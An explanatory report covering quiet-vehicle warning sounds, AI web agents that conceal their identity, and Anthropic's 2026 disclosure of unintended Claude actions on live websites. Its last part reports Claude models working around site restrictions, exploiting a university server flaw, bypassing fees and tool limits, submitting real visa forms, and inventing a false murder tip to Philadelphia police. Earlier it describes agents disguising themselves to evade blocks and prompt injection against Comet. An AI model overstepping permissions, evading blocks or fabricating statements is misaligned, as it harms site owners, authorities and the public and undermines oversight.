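distance ratio = 10^(difference in decibels ÷ 20)

| Speed (km/h) | Electric or hybrid (decibels) | Petrol (decibels) | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 1.3 |

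At 10 km/h, an electric car should sound as loud as a petrol car 2.4 times farther away. *Probability of Detection of Electric Vehicles with Added Warning Sounds* (Roan, Neurauter and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people heard electric cars from an average of 14 metres away and cars with engines from about 36 metres.

Blind people lose the most when cars are quiet. They listen to traffic to judge when to cross, to keep a straight line across a junction, and to notice a car turning or backing out of a driveway. They also listen for running engines to tell when a stationary car may move. Sighted people who are looking elsewhere depend on sound too. In one test, NHTSA's researchers blindfolded everyone and found that blind and sighted people were equally good at hearing cars approach.

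In an earlier test, 48 legally blind people listened to recordings of petrol cars and of hybrids running on battery power. Against suburban background noise, they heard a petrol car approaching at 6 mph about 5.5 seconds before it arrived, but a hybrid only 3.3 seconds before. Hybrids were easier to hear only when slowing down, because their energy-recovering brakes made a distinctive sound.

### The US and UN rules

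The UN's counterpart to the US rule is UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017), which EU law also uses. The table gives its original text.

| | US rule | UN rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving forwards | Must sound up to 30 km/h | Must sound up to 20 km/h |
| Reversing | Must sound | Must sound, at 47 decibels or more |
| Standing still | Must sound unless in park | May sound |
| Loudness | Minimum levels in two or four separate bands of pitch | At least 50 decibels at 10 km/h and 56 at 20 km/h, with minimum levels in two bands |
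| Effect of speed | Gets louder | Pitch rises by at least 0.8% per km/h |

The UN rule also limits the warning sound to 75 decibels, measured two metres away.

The UN's overall minimum of 50 decibels is modest. The quiet cars that NHTSA measured at 10 km/h averaged 51 decibels with no added sound, so added sound is needed to meet the minimums for particular frequency bands rather than the overall one. If the two sets of measurements are comparable, a car that only just meets the overall minimum is almost 9 decibels quieter than the average petrol car in NHTSA's tests.

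Both rules cover road vehicles, so they apply to driverless taxis but not to pavement robots.

### How early people hear the sound

NHTSA wanted people to hear a car approaching at 10 km/h while it was still at least two seconds, or about five metres, away. To check the agency's sound levels, researchers played the sounds of approaching vehicles through headphones, over background noise, and asked people to press a button when they heard a vehicle. They calculated the detection distance by multiplying the vehicle's speed by the time between the button press and its arrival.

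A sound at the minimum level in four separate frequency bands gave people 4.5 seconds, or 12.5 metres, of warning. A recording of a petrol car gave them 3.1 seconds, and a sound with two bands, both below the minimum level, gave them 1.4 seconds.

Using several frequency bands makes it less likely that other noise will drown out the whole sound. NHTSA's researchers recorded street noise at 17 places in Newton, Massachusetts, and calculated how often at least one band would be audible. The chance was about 55% with one band, 81% with two, 93% with three and 97% with four. If noise masked each band independently, the figures for two, three and four would be 80%, 91% and 96%, so each extra band adds an almost independent chance of hearing the car.

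Two seconds is enough time for someone at the kerb to decide not to step out, but someone who has just stepped out cannot finish crossing in that time. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second takes about three seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide.

Roan and colleagues tested warning sounds on sixteen people wearing sleep masks, who sat beside a test track while loudspeakers played city noise around them. An electric Chevrolet Bolt drove past, either with one of four sounds designed to meet the US rule or with no added sound. On average, people heard the sounds from farther away than NHTSA's minimum distance. But as with the drone sightings, a good average can hide the late detections that matter most. At 10 km/h, some people had not heard the car by the time it reached the minimum distance.

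Engine noise does not guarantee detection either. In an earlier study by the same group, people with impaired vision sometimes missed a car or heard it late, and this happened with every type of car, including the petrol one. At 10 km/h, they detected the petrol car significantly better than the electric and hybrid cars, including two with warning sounds that predated the final US rule.

### Pedestrian casualties in Britain and the United States

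Casualty studies disagree about how much a car's quietness adds to the risk of hitting a pedestrian. *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero* (Edwards, Moore and Higgins, 2024) used British police records of 96,285 pedestrians hit by cars or taxis between 2013 and 2017, and divided the casualties by the estimated miles each type of vehicle drove. Electric and hybrid vehicles together hit 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles, compared with 2.40 for petrol and diesel vehicles, a ratio of 2.15. The ratio was nearly three in towns and cities, but there was no clear difference in rural areas. Edwards and colleagues suggested that urban noise makes quiet cars harder to hear.

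The records did not give the type of engine for 24% of the casualties. Even if petrol or diesel vehicles had hit all of these people, the ratio would still be 1.63. The bigger problem is that the study combined hybrids with fully electric cars. Hybrids outnumbered electric cars by about ten to one in 2017, so the result is mostly about hybrids.

*Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) separated fully electric cars from hybrids for 2019 to 2023. Fully electric cars hit 57.8 pedestrians per billion miles, hybrids 120.1, and petrol and diesel cars 58.9. Pedestrians hit by electric cars were also no more likely to suffer severe injuries.

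In the United States, NHTSA's *Updated Analysis of Pedestrian and Pedalcyclist Crashes With Hybrid Vehicles* (2017) compared pedestrian crashes with other crashes because the agency had no mileage figures for hybrids.

| Study | Place and years | Vehicles compared with petrol and diesel | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Britain, 2013–17 | Hybrid and electric together | 2.15 (2.05–2.26) |
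| NHTSA | 16 US states, 2000–11 | Hybrid and electric together | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Wadud | Britain, 2019–23 | Hybrid | 2.04 (1.73–2.40) |
| Wadud | Britain, 2019–23 | Fully electric | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) |

### Why the results conflict

Taxis probably explain part of the high British figure for hybrids. Many British taxis are hybrids, and according to Wadud they are driven three to four times as far as a typical private car, mostly in towns. Wadud's estimate of hybrid mileage does not allow for this. If a fifth of hybrids were taxis driven 3.5 times as far as the rest, hybrids' true mileage would be 1.5 times the estimate and the ratio would fall from 2.04 to 1.36. The remaining excess could come from driving where there are more pedestrians.

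Fully electric cars are also quiet, so if quietness alone doubled the risk, they should have a high casualty rate too. But they are newer than hybrids on average, so more of them have automatic braking and a warning sound. The ratio of 0.99 may therefore reflect both a small danger from quietness and a benefit from better equipment.

The best evidence that quietness does some harm comes from low speeds. In NHTSA's study, the ratio for hybrids rose to 1.52 in manoeuvres such as turning, reversing and parking, when hybrids run mainly on electricity. Across all manoeuvres, the agency found almost no difference in cities of more than 600,000 people and a ratio of 1.25 elsewhere, which is nearly the reverse of the British pattern. Traffic noise in big cities may drown out petrol cars too, or the British urban figure may mainly reflect taxis.

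### Did the warning sounds reduce casualties?

New electric and hybrid car models in the UK have had to make warning sounds since July 2019. Wadud compared casualty rates per billion miles before and after that date.

| Vehicle | 2014–18 | 2019–23 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully electric | 137.2 | 57.8 | 58% |
| Hybrid | 201.6 | 120.1 | 40% |
| Petrol and diesel | 73.6 | 58.9 | 20% |

The larger falls for electric and hybrid cars are consistent with a benefit from the sounds, and Wadud thinks the rule probably contributed. But the timing does not fit well with the rule. The rate for electric cars had already dropped from 329 in 2014 to 121 in 2016, based on very few casualties. The rate for hybrids fell by 30% in 2020 alone, too fast for a rule that covered only new models. The pandemic, which changed how much people drove and walked, is a more likely cause. Wadud suggests looking at casualties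 by speed, since the sounds should help mainly in slow traffic.

NHTSA predicted that its rule would prevent 2,390 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists over the lifetime of model year 2020 vehicles, at a cost of about $42 million. This prediction assumes that most of the extra crashes among hybrids happen because people can't hear the vehicles. If taxi use or other driving patterns cause many of those crashes, the benefit is smaller.

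### Presence and intention

People can tell from a warning sound that a car is there. Changes in pitch or volume also give them some idea of the car's speed, but not of whether it will stop for them.

Even an electric car's current movement can be hard to judge by ear. *Perception of electric vehicles with AVAS*, from the German insurers' accident research group UDV, describes virtual-reality tests of the warning sound (AVAS) with 69 people who had normal sight and hearing. When cars approached at a steady speed, the sound made hardly any difference, because people could see them. When an electric car accelerated, people overestimated how long it would take to arrive. The warning sound reduced this error, but people still judged a petrol car's arrival more accurately.

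Failing to notice that a car is accelerating can be dangerous. If a car 30 metres away is moving at 10 km/h, a pedestrian who expects its speed to stay the same will think it is almost 11 seconds away. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the higher rate in the German tests, it will arrive in about four seconds. UDV wants the UN rule to require sounds that make acceleration clear, and to apply above 20 km/h.

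A driverless taxi has no one to wave a pedestrian across, so some designers add external lights, symbols or text to show what it will do. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) combined such a display with audible messages in a simulated street, for hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The simulation included tyre noise, a BMW warning sound and two levels of city noise. Combining the display with sound makes sense because a blind person cannot read the display, a deaf person cannot hear the message, and traffic may make it inaudible to everyone else.

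### Relying on a signal too much

A display is useful only if people act on it, but they may then stop checking what the car is doing. Suppose that once in every 1,000 encounters, a display wrongly shows that the car is stopping. A pedestrian who trusts the display completely will step in front of a moving car at that rate, while one who also watches the car and notices 98% of these errors will do so once in 50,000 encounters. A display on one car also cannot show whether a car in the next lane will stop.

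Designers can reduce this risk by making the display show what the car is doing, such as "stopping", instead of telling people to cross. The message should appear only once the car has begun to brake, so that people can check it against the car's movement.

Edwards and colleagues warn that pedestrians may rely too much on silence and step into the road when they hear nothing. Warning sounds could strengthen this habit if people come to expect every moving car to make a noise, which would make older electric cars without the sounds more dangerous. The original UN rule let drivers pause the sound. Japan and the carmakers' association OICA later proposed banning the pause switch, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

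### Noise and crowded streets

People can hear sound without equipment, whereas pilots need a receiver to pick up a radio beacon. *A Non-Invasive Method for the Safe Interaction of Cities and Electric Vehicle* (2018) proposed a detector for pedestrians and cyclists that would pick up the high-frequency sounds electric cars already make. This would add no noise to the street, but it would protect only people who had bought a detector, kept it charged and carried it with them.

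The main objection to warning sounds is that everyone else has to listen to them too. According to *Acoustic Performance of Stone Mastic Asphalts with Crumb Rubber and Polymeric Additives*, electric cars make streets quieter mainly at low speeds. The rules add noise back at those speeds. In *Perceived Annoyance in Multi-source Electric Vehicle AVAS Environments* (Kullukcu, Krautwurm and colleagues, 2026), ten people rated recordings and simulated sounds of passing electric cars for annoyance on a scale of 0 to 100. One car averaged 46.4 and two passing at once averaged 52.9. Differences in loudness did not explain the ratings, so turning the sounds down might not remove the annoyance. But the sample is too small to show how residents of a busy street would react.

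The sounds can also mask one another. Ten equally loud cars at the same distance produce 10 decibels more than one. If a car must stand out from the background by a fixed amount to be heard, a background 10 decibels louder cuts the detection distance by about two-thirds. Making every car louder would not help, because the background would rise too. Petrol cars have the same problem. People near heavy traffic know that cars are there, but it is harder for them to tell which one is moving towards them.

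Regulators have to decide whether a stationary car should add to this noise. The US rule requires a stationary car to make sound when it is out of park, because it could move at any moment. In UN talks in 2023, the World Blind Union asked for sound at standstill and at speeds up to 32 km/h, while the UN's working group was considering a ban on sound at standstill, according to GlobalAutoRegs. As a compromise, a driverless taxi could stay silent while it waits and start making sound a few seconds before it moves off.

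Pavement robots could use quieter sounds than cars because they move more slowly. A robot travelling at 6 km/h towards someone standing still covers 3.3 metres in two seconds, compared with 5.6 metres for a car at 10 km/h, so it could give the same two-second warning with a sound about 4 decibels quieter. *Evaluation of auditory alerting systems for safe electric scooter operations* (Walton, Torija and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of scooter sounds with 88 people in virtual reality and field trials. These sounds may be a closer model for pavement robots than car sounds. A robot that can detect people could also reduce noise by staying silent until it is on course to collide with someone, but anyone its sensors missed would get no warning.

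## AI agents that websites cannot tell from people

A website registers every visit, but its owner may be unable to tell whether the visitor was a person or an AI agent. An agent here means a program that uses a language model to choose its own clicks and carry out a user's request. An owner who cannot tell agents from people cannot set separate rules for agents or contact the company behind one that misbehaves. Since 2025, the AI company Perplexity has been in two public disputes over whether its agents hide what they are.

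### What a website receives

A browser gets a page by sending the site's server a short message called an HTTP request. The request specifies the page and includes several header lines. The user-agent line gives the type of browser and operating system. Another line usually carries cookies, pieces of text that the site stored in the browser earlier and uses to recognise a logged-in customer. The server also receives the internet address the request came from.

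None of this tells the site who decided to open the page. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a US appeals court's description of how the assistant shops on Amazon:

1. The user tells the assistant what to find.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
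3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

The user's browser then follows the instructions, so Amazon receives requests from the user's own computer, with the user's IP address and cookies. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is easier to spot because its requests come from a data centre, and few human shoppers' requests do.

A site can also use behaviour, such as how fast a visitor clicks, to guess whether the visitor is an agent, but it will wrongly flag some people. Suppose agents make 200 of every 10,000 visits, and a site's detector flags 90% of those visits and 1% of visits by people. It will flag 180 visits by agents and 98 by people, so more than a third of the flagged visits will be by people.

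### Presence, identity and purpose

A website's operator may not be able to tell whether an agent is present, whose agent it is, or what it is there to do. When Comet shops on Amazon, the cookies identify the customer's account, but Amazon may not know that an agent is using the account. When a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) identifies itself, the operator knows it is a program and which company runs it, but not what the company will do with the pages.

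An agent's purpose is harder for a website to establish than its presence or identity, because the same requests can serve different ends. An agent that opens 50 product pages may be comparing kettles for one shopper or copying prices for a competitor. Signals can help the site establish presence and identity, but the site mostly has to rely on the developer to state the purpose truthfully.

### Names, robots.txt and address ranges

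The user-agent line is the simplest and weakest signal. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and helps them block unwanted bots, lists the names that major AI crawlers declare there in its *Bot reference*. Any program can put any text in the line, so a bot can pose as a browser or a well-regarded crawler. Many browsers that share Chrome's open-source code send almost the same line as Chrome, so a Chrome-like line does not prove intent to deceive.

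Sites can also give information to agents through robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site that lists which parts each named crawler may visit. A site can bar one crawler from a single folder or all crawlers from the whole site. Nothing enforces these limits, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls the file "a guide, not a rule". Robots.txt dates from a time when most automated visitors were crawlers, so developers disagree about whether it applies to an agent that opens a single page at a user's request.

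Published address ranges are harder to fake. A developer lists the internet addresses that its agents use, and a site compares each visitor's address with the list. An impostor can write a false address on a request, but the server's reply then goes to that address, so the impostor never gets the page. The method works only for agents that run on known servers, not for one on a customer's laptop. A site can also misidentify an agent when several companies rent browsers from the same cloud service.

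### How a signed request works

A digital signature ties a request to a developer wherever the request comes from. HTTP Message Signatures is an internet standard for signing requests, and Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that applies it to bots and agents. The process has six steps:

1. The developer creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
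2. Before each request, the agent's software lists the parts that the signature will cover, such as the name of the site. It adds the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The software computes a signature from this text with the private key, and attaches both to the request as header lines.
4. The site's server looks up the developer's public key.
5. The server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part or signed with a different key.
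6. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the site decides whether to let the agent in.

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed those parts of the request. If the signed parts include the site's name, a dishonest site cannot reuse the signature to pose as the agent elsewhere. But if they include little else, anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Short expiry times and single-use numbers reduce this risk.

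The signature does not show what the agent is there to do, whether it is safe, or whether the user approved its actions. An unsigned request could come from a person or an agent, because people do not sign their requests. Signing therefore helps a site recognise only the agents whose developers want them recognised.

Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on the user's computer. If the developer puts the same private key in every copy of its browser, someone will extract it and sign whatever they like. The developer could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there. It could also give each copy its own key, but that would make users easier to track.

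### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded how 30 prominent agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could do most of a task unaided and had either a large following or a major developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents.

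| Finding | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes a stable user-agent line and address ranges | 7 |
| Agent uses a Chrome-like user-agent line and a home or local address | 6 |
| Agent signs its requests | 1 |
| Developer states that its crawlers obey robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent reaches websites | 16 |

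Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. BrowserUse's developer, by contrast, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so the table shows what developers disclose, which may differ from what their agents do. An agent may obey robots.txt even if its developer has never said so. A company's promise about its crawlers may not cover its shopping agent. The Index also counts products rather than visits. If ChatGPT Agent made half of all agent visits, half of all agent visits would be signed even though 29 of the 30 products did not sign.

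In 2026, more agents may have begun signing, but at least one large new product apparently browses without identifying itself at all. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says this about Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Tech.co's *Cloudflare Says Perplexity’s AI Bots Ignore No-Crawl Directives* reports that Cloudflare investigated after customers complained about the crawling. Cloudflare set up test sites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, then asked Perplexity questions about them. It reported that Perplexity still described their contents. When a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Cloudflare saw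 further requests from other networks with an ordinary browser's user-agent line. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity (2025) replied the next day that its assistant is not a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user asks a question and neither stores the page for later nor trains models on it. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity attributed three to six million daily requests to BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, and said that its own use of the service came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. By those figures, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of the requests.

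If that is right, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale of the disguised traffic. But a mistake about total traffic does not explain how Perplexity could describe test sites that barred it. The argument about users explains this better, since Cloudflare's staff asked the questions and so were the users. Under that argument, robots.txt may not have applied, but this would not justify an agent changing its name after a site has blocked it. Perplexity denies doing this.

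Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose user-driven fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare saw no further requests under other names. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) contrasted this result with Perplexity's claim that Cloudflare did not understand modern assistants. An assistant can therefore act for a user and still obey robots.txt, although the user then gets no answer from that site.

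### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about agents that log in and buy things. Kaba (2025) set out Amazon's version in a lawyer's letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was operating in its store identified as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

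Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

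On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The federal law applies to a person who enters a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the user was the person who entered Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person".

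The court's ruling covered only the two hacking laws, and the judges noted that the answer might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer contacts the site directly. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users.

The ruling gives developers an incentive to send every request through the user's computer, which lowers their risk under the hacking laws but makes their agents harder for sites to recognise. An agent that runs on its developer's servers carries more legal risk, even though a site can identify it by checking published addresses.

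On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

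Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might survive (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had since cut parts of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has finally decided whether Perplexity's agent must declare itself.

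### Whether an agent acting for a user must declare itself

Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant". On this view, a person who sends an assistant to a shop does not have to tell the shopkeeper, and a customer who may use any browser should be free to use any AI. The Ninth Circuit gave this argument some weight when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The American Civil Liberties Union and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation also supported Perplexity, in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

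Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison fits Perplexity's first service, which ordered through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet. A Comet user has an Amazon account and pays Amazon directly, whereas a diner orders and pays through the delivery app.

Amazon's security argument is stronger. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant and steal users' data. Staufer and colleagues also describe flaws that let a malicious web page give the assistant commands, a technique called prompt injection. A human assistant who is tricked harms one employer, but a flaw in an agent can affect all its users at once. If the agent identifies itself, a site that learns of the flaw can suspend it without affecting other customers. Otherwise, the site has to accept the risk or challenge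 everyone.

Amazon has commercial motives too. In its letter, it complains that Comet may miss the best price and does not offer to add items to an existing delivery, drawbacks a customer could reasonably accept. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that, according to Perplexity, Amazon really objects because agents do not look at advertisements.

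Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an agent identifies itself. A law could require agents to identify themselves and bar sites from refusing them without a good reason, such as a security flaw. This would address Amazon's security argument and preserve the user's choice of assistant, but someone would have to decide which reasons are good enough. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that ordinary people may break the law by accident if sites can enforce every barrier in their terms, but that a server's owner also needs to be able to turn away hostile visitors.

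### Why declaring can cost an agent access

An AI agent that identifies itself to a website may lose access. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

A simple model shows when declaring pays. Let b be the share of sites that block declared agents, d the chance that a site catches an undeclared one, and P the penalty for being caught, measured in successful visits. On average, a declared agent gains 1 − b per visit and an undeclared agent gains (1 − d) − d × P. Declaring is the better choice when

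b < d × (1 + P)

| Sites that block declared agents | Chance of catching an undeclared agent | Penalty needed to make declaring pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | More than 4 successful visits |
| 50% | 25% | More than 1 successful visit |
| 20% | 10% | More than 1 successful visit |
| 5% | 10% | None |

Sites can therefore encourage developers to declare their agents by blocking fewer declared agents as well as by catching more undeclared ones. But developers respond to what most sites do, so a single shop that welcomes declared agents bears any cost of doing so while barely changing how sites treat them on average.

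Websites can still block agents that do not identify themselves. Amazon says Muse did not identify itself, but Amazon began blocking it on 20 September 2026, after Meta refused a request to remove the store from Muse. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment details.

### Separate entrances and proof of permission

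*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that websites direct declared agents to a section made for them. A site's robots.txt file would point agents there through an entry for a new name, "AgentBot", and in that section an agent could present its credentials and find out which services it may use. The site could still block scrapers and let people browse as before. A well-designed section would give developers a reason to declare their agents, because an agent makes fewer mistakes with a clear list of products and prices than with screenshots. But a shop that earns money from advertisements has little reason to build one unless it can charge agents for entry or expects to lose customers without it.

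Delegation goes further than signing because it shows the user's permission as well as the developer's name. The credentials could show that a particular customer has authorised the agent to spend up to $50 on groceries. The site could then refuse a $500 order even if someone had hijacked the agent. Of these signals, delegation comes closest to revealing the agent's purpose, but it shows only what the user has allowed, not what the agent will do.

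Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary disclosure has not worked well enough and that governments may need to set requirements. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage that secretive developers have over honest ones, but it would do little about developers who already ignore the law.

All of these remedies reduce privacy, and how much depends on who holds the key. If a million users share one developer's key, a signature reveals which product someone uses and little else. If someone runs their own agent with their own key, the signature identifies that person on every site the agent visits. Proof of permission can reveal more, including spending limits. Declaring an agent may also expose a disability, if someone uses the agent because they cannot easily operate a website themselves.

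Anonymous tokens would solve part of the problem by letting a trusted issuer vouch that a visitor has permission without telling the site who the visitor is. The site then cannot single out one user whose agent misbehaves, so it has to limit how many tokens each user gets. Someone must also choose the issuers. Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity from its verified list shows how much influence a gatekeeper can have, and people who write their own agents may struggle to get onto any list.

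### What an agent can do without being recognised

When a site cannot recognise an agent, the agent has to prevent most problems itself, like a drone near a pilot who has not seen it. It can start by reading the site's robots.txt file and terms of use, which on some sites will show that it must identify itself as an agent or leave. Amazon's terms, for example, require agents to disclose what they are, so an agent that passes as a person violates them.

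An agent can also limit how fast it sends requests. A shopper might open a page every ten seconds, while an agent could open dozens in that time. Keeping to a human pace protects a small site's server, but limiting each agent does not cap total traffic. If 10,000 people send their agents to the same ticket seller at once, and each opens a page every ten seconds, the site receives 1,000 requests a second. A developer whose servers direct all the agents, as Perplexity's do, can count them and limit their combined requests to each site.

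The right response to an error depends on its cause. If the server is overloaded, the agent should wait before retrying, and double the wait after each failure. An agent that waits one second, then two, then four and so on will retry five times in the first minute, compared with 60 times for one that retries every second. Each wait should also include a random amount, or agents that failed together will all retry at the same time. If the site has refused access, waiting is pointless, and the agent should stop and tell its user. It should not look for a way round the refusal. Anthropic's Claude models did so on some live websites in 2026.

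Finally, an agent can ask its user before doing anything it cannot undo. Websites already put a confirmation page before many such actions, but the page works only if a person reads it. An agent that clicks "confirm" on its own removes a safeguard the site's owner believes is still there. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents, all browser agents, ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. ChatGPT Agent also asks before checkout, while Comet proceeds without asking once the user has given it a task.

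Asking too often is also risky, because people stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong item in one purchase out of 100. A user who catches 90% of the mistakes will receive a wrong item once in 1,000 purchases. If constant requests make the user careless and they catch only 30%, it will happen about once in 143. The agent should therefore ask before acts such as sending a message or buying a non-refundable ticket, but not before adding something to a basket.

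## Unintended actions by Claude on live websites in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, disclosed cases in which Claude had worked around websites' restrictions instead of stopping, or had submitted real forms when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers both tests and the company's own use of Claude.

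### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic found most of the cases by searching transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task. It began on 23 July with transcripts of cybersecurity tests, in which models attack practice systems and should have no internet access. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had scanned about 141,000 of these transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them, dating from January.

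Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. According to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company also searched tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and later began looking for milder cases.

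Anthropic sorts the milder cases into four kinds. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes seven examples, including these:

| Kind of action | Example | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server through a software flaw | A public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found another way to run the calculation | A university |
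| Submitting a sensitive form | An unreleased model submitted a real form when the practice version was unavailable | A government agency |
| Reaching restricted data | Claude Mythos 5 obtained data without paying the usual fee | A state agency |
| Getting round limits on its own web tools | Several models, including Claude Opus 5, bypassed limits meant to block unwanted actions | Anthropic |

Some of these actions happened more than once. The unreleased model submitted the real form several times in one evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. A State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's live website. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice-form submissions, so it is unclear whether the two accounts overlap.

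Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. The case that drew the most attention does not fit this description, because nothing had blocked the model.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking a test on randomly selected web pages. It had to invent example tasks for each page and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was an appeal for information about an unsolved murder.

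At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reprints the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

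The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notification to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished technical checks. By the police's dates, 72 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and another nine before it told them.

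The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but that this assessment could change with further analysis. Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones.

### Who could have noticed

The model was best placed to prevent the tip because it could see the page about a real homicide and had just made up the sighting. Anthropic had told it not to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give personal details or "submit anything destructive", but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. A false witness statement is arguably destructive, but the model had to infer that.

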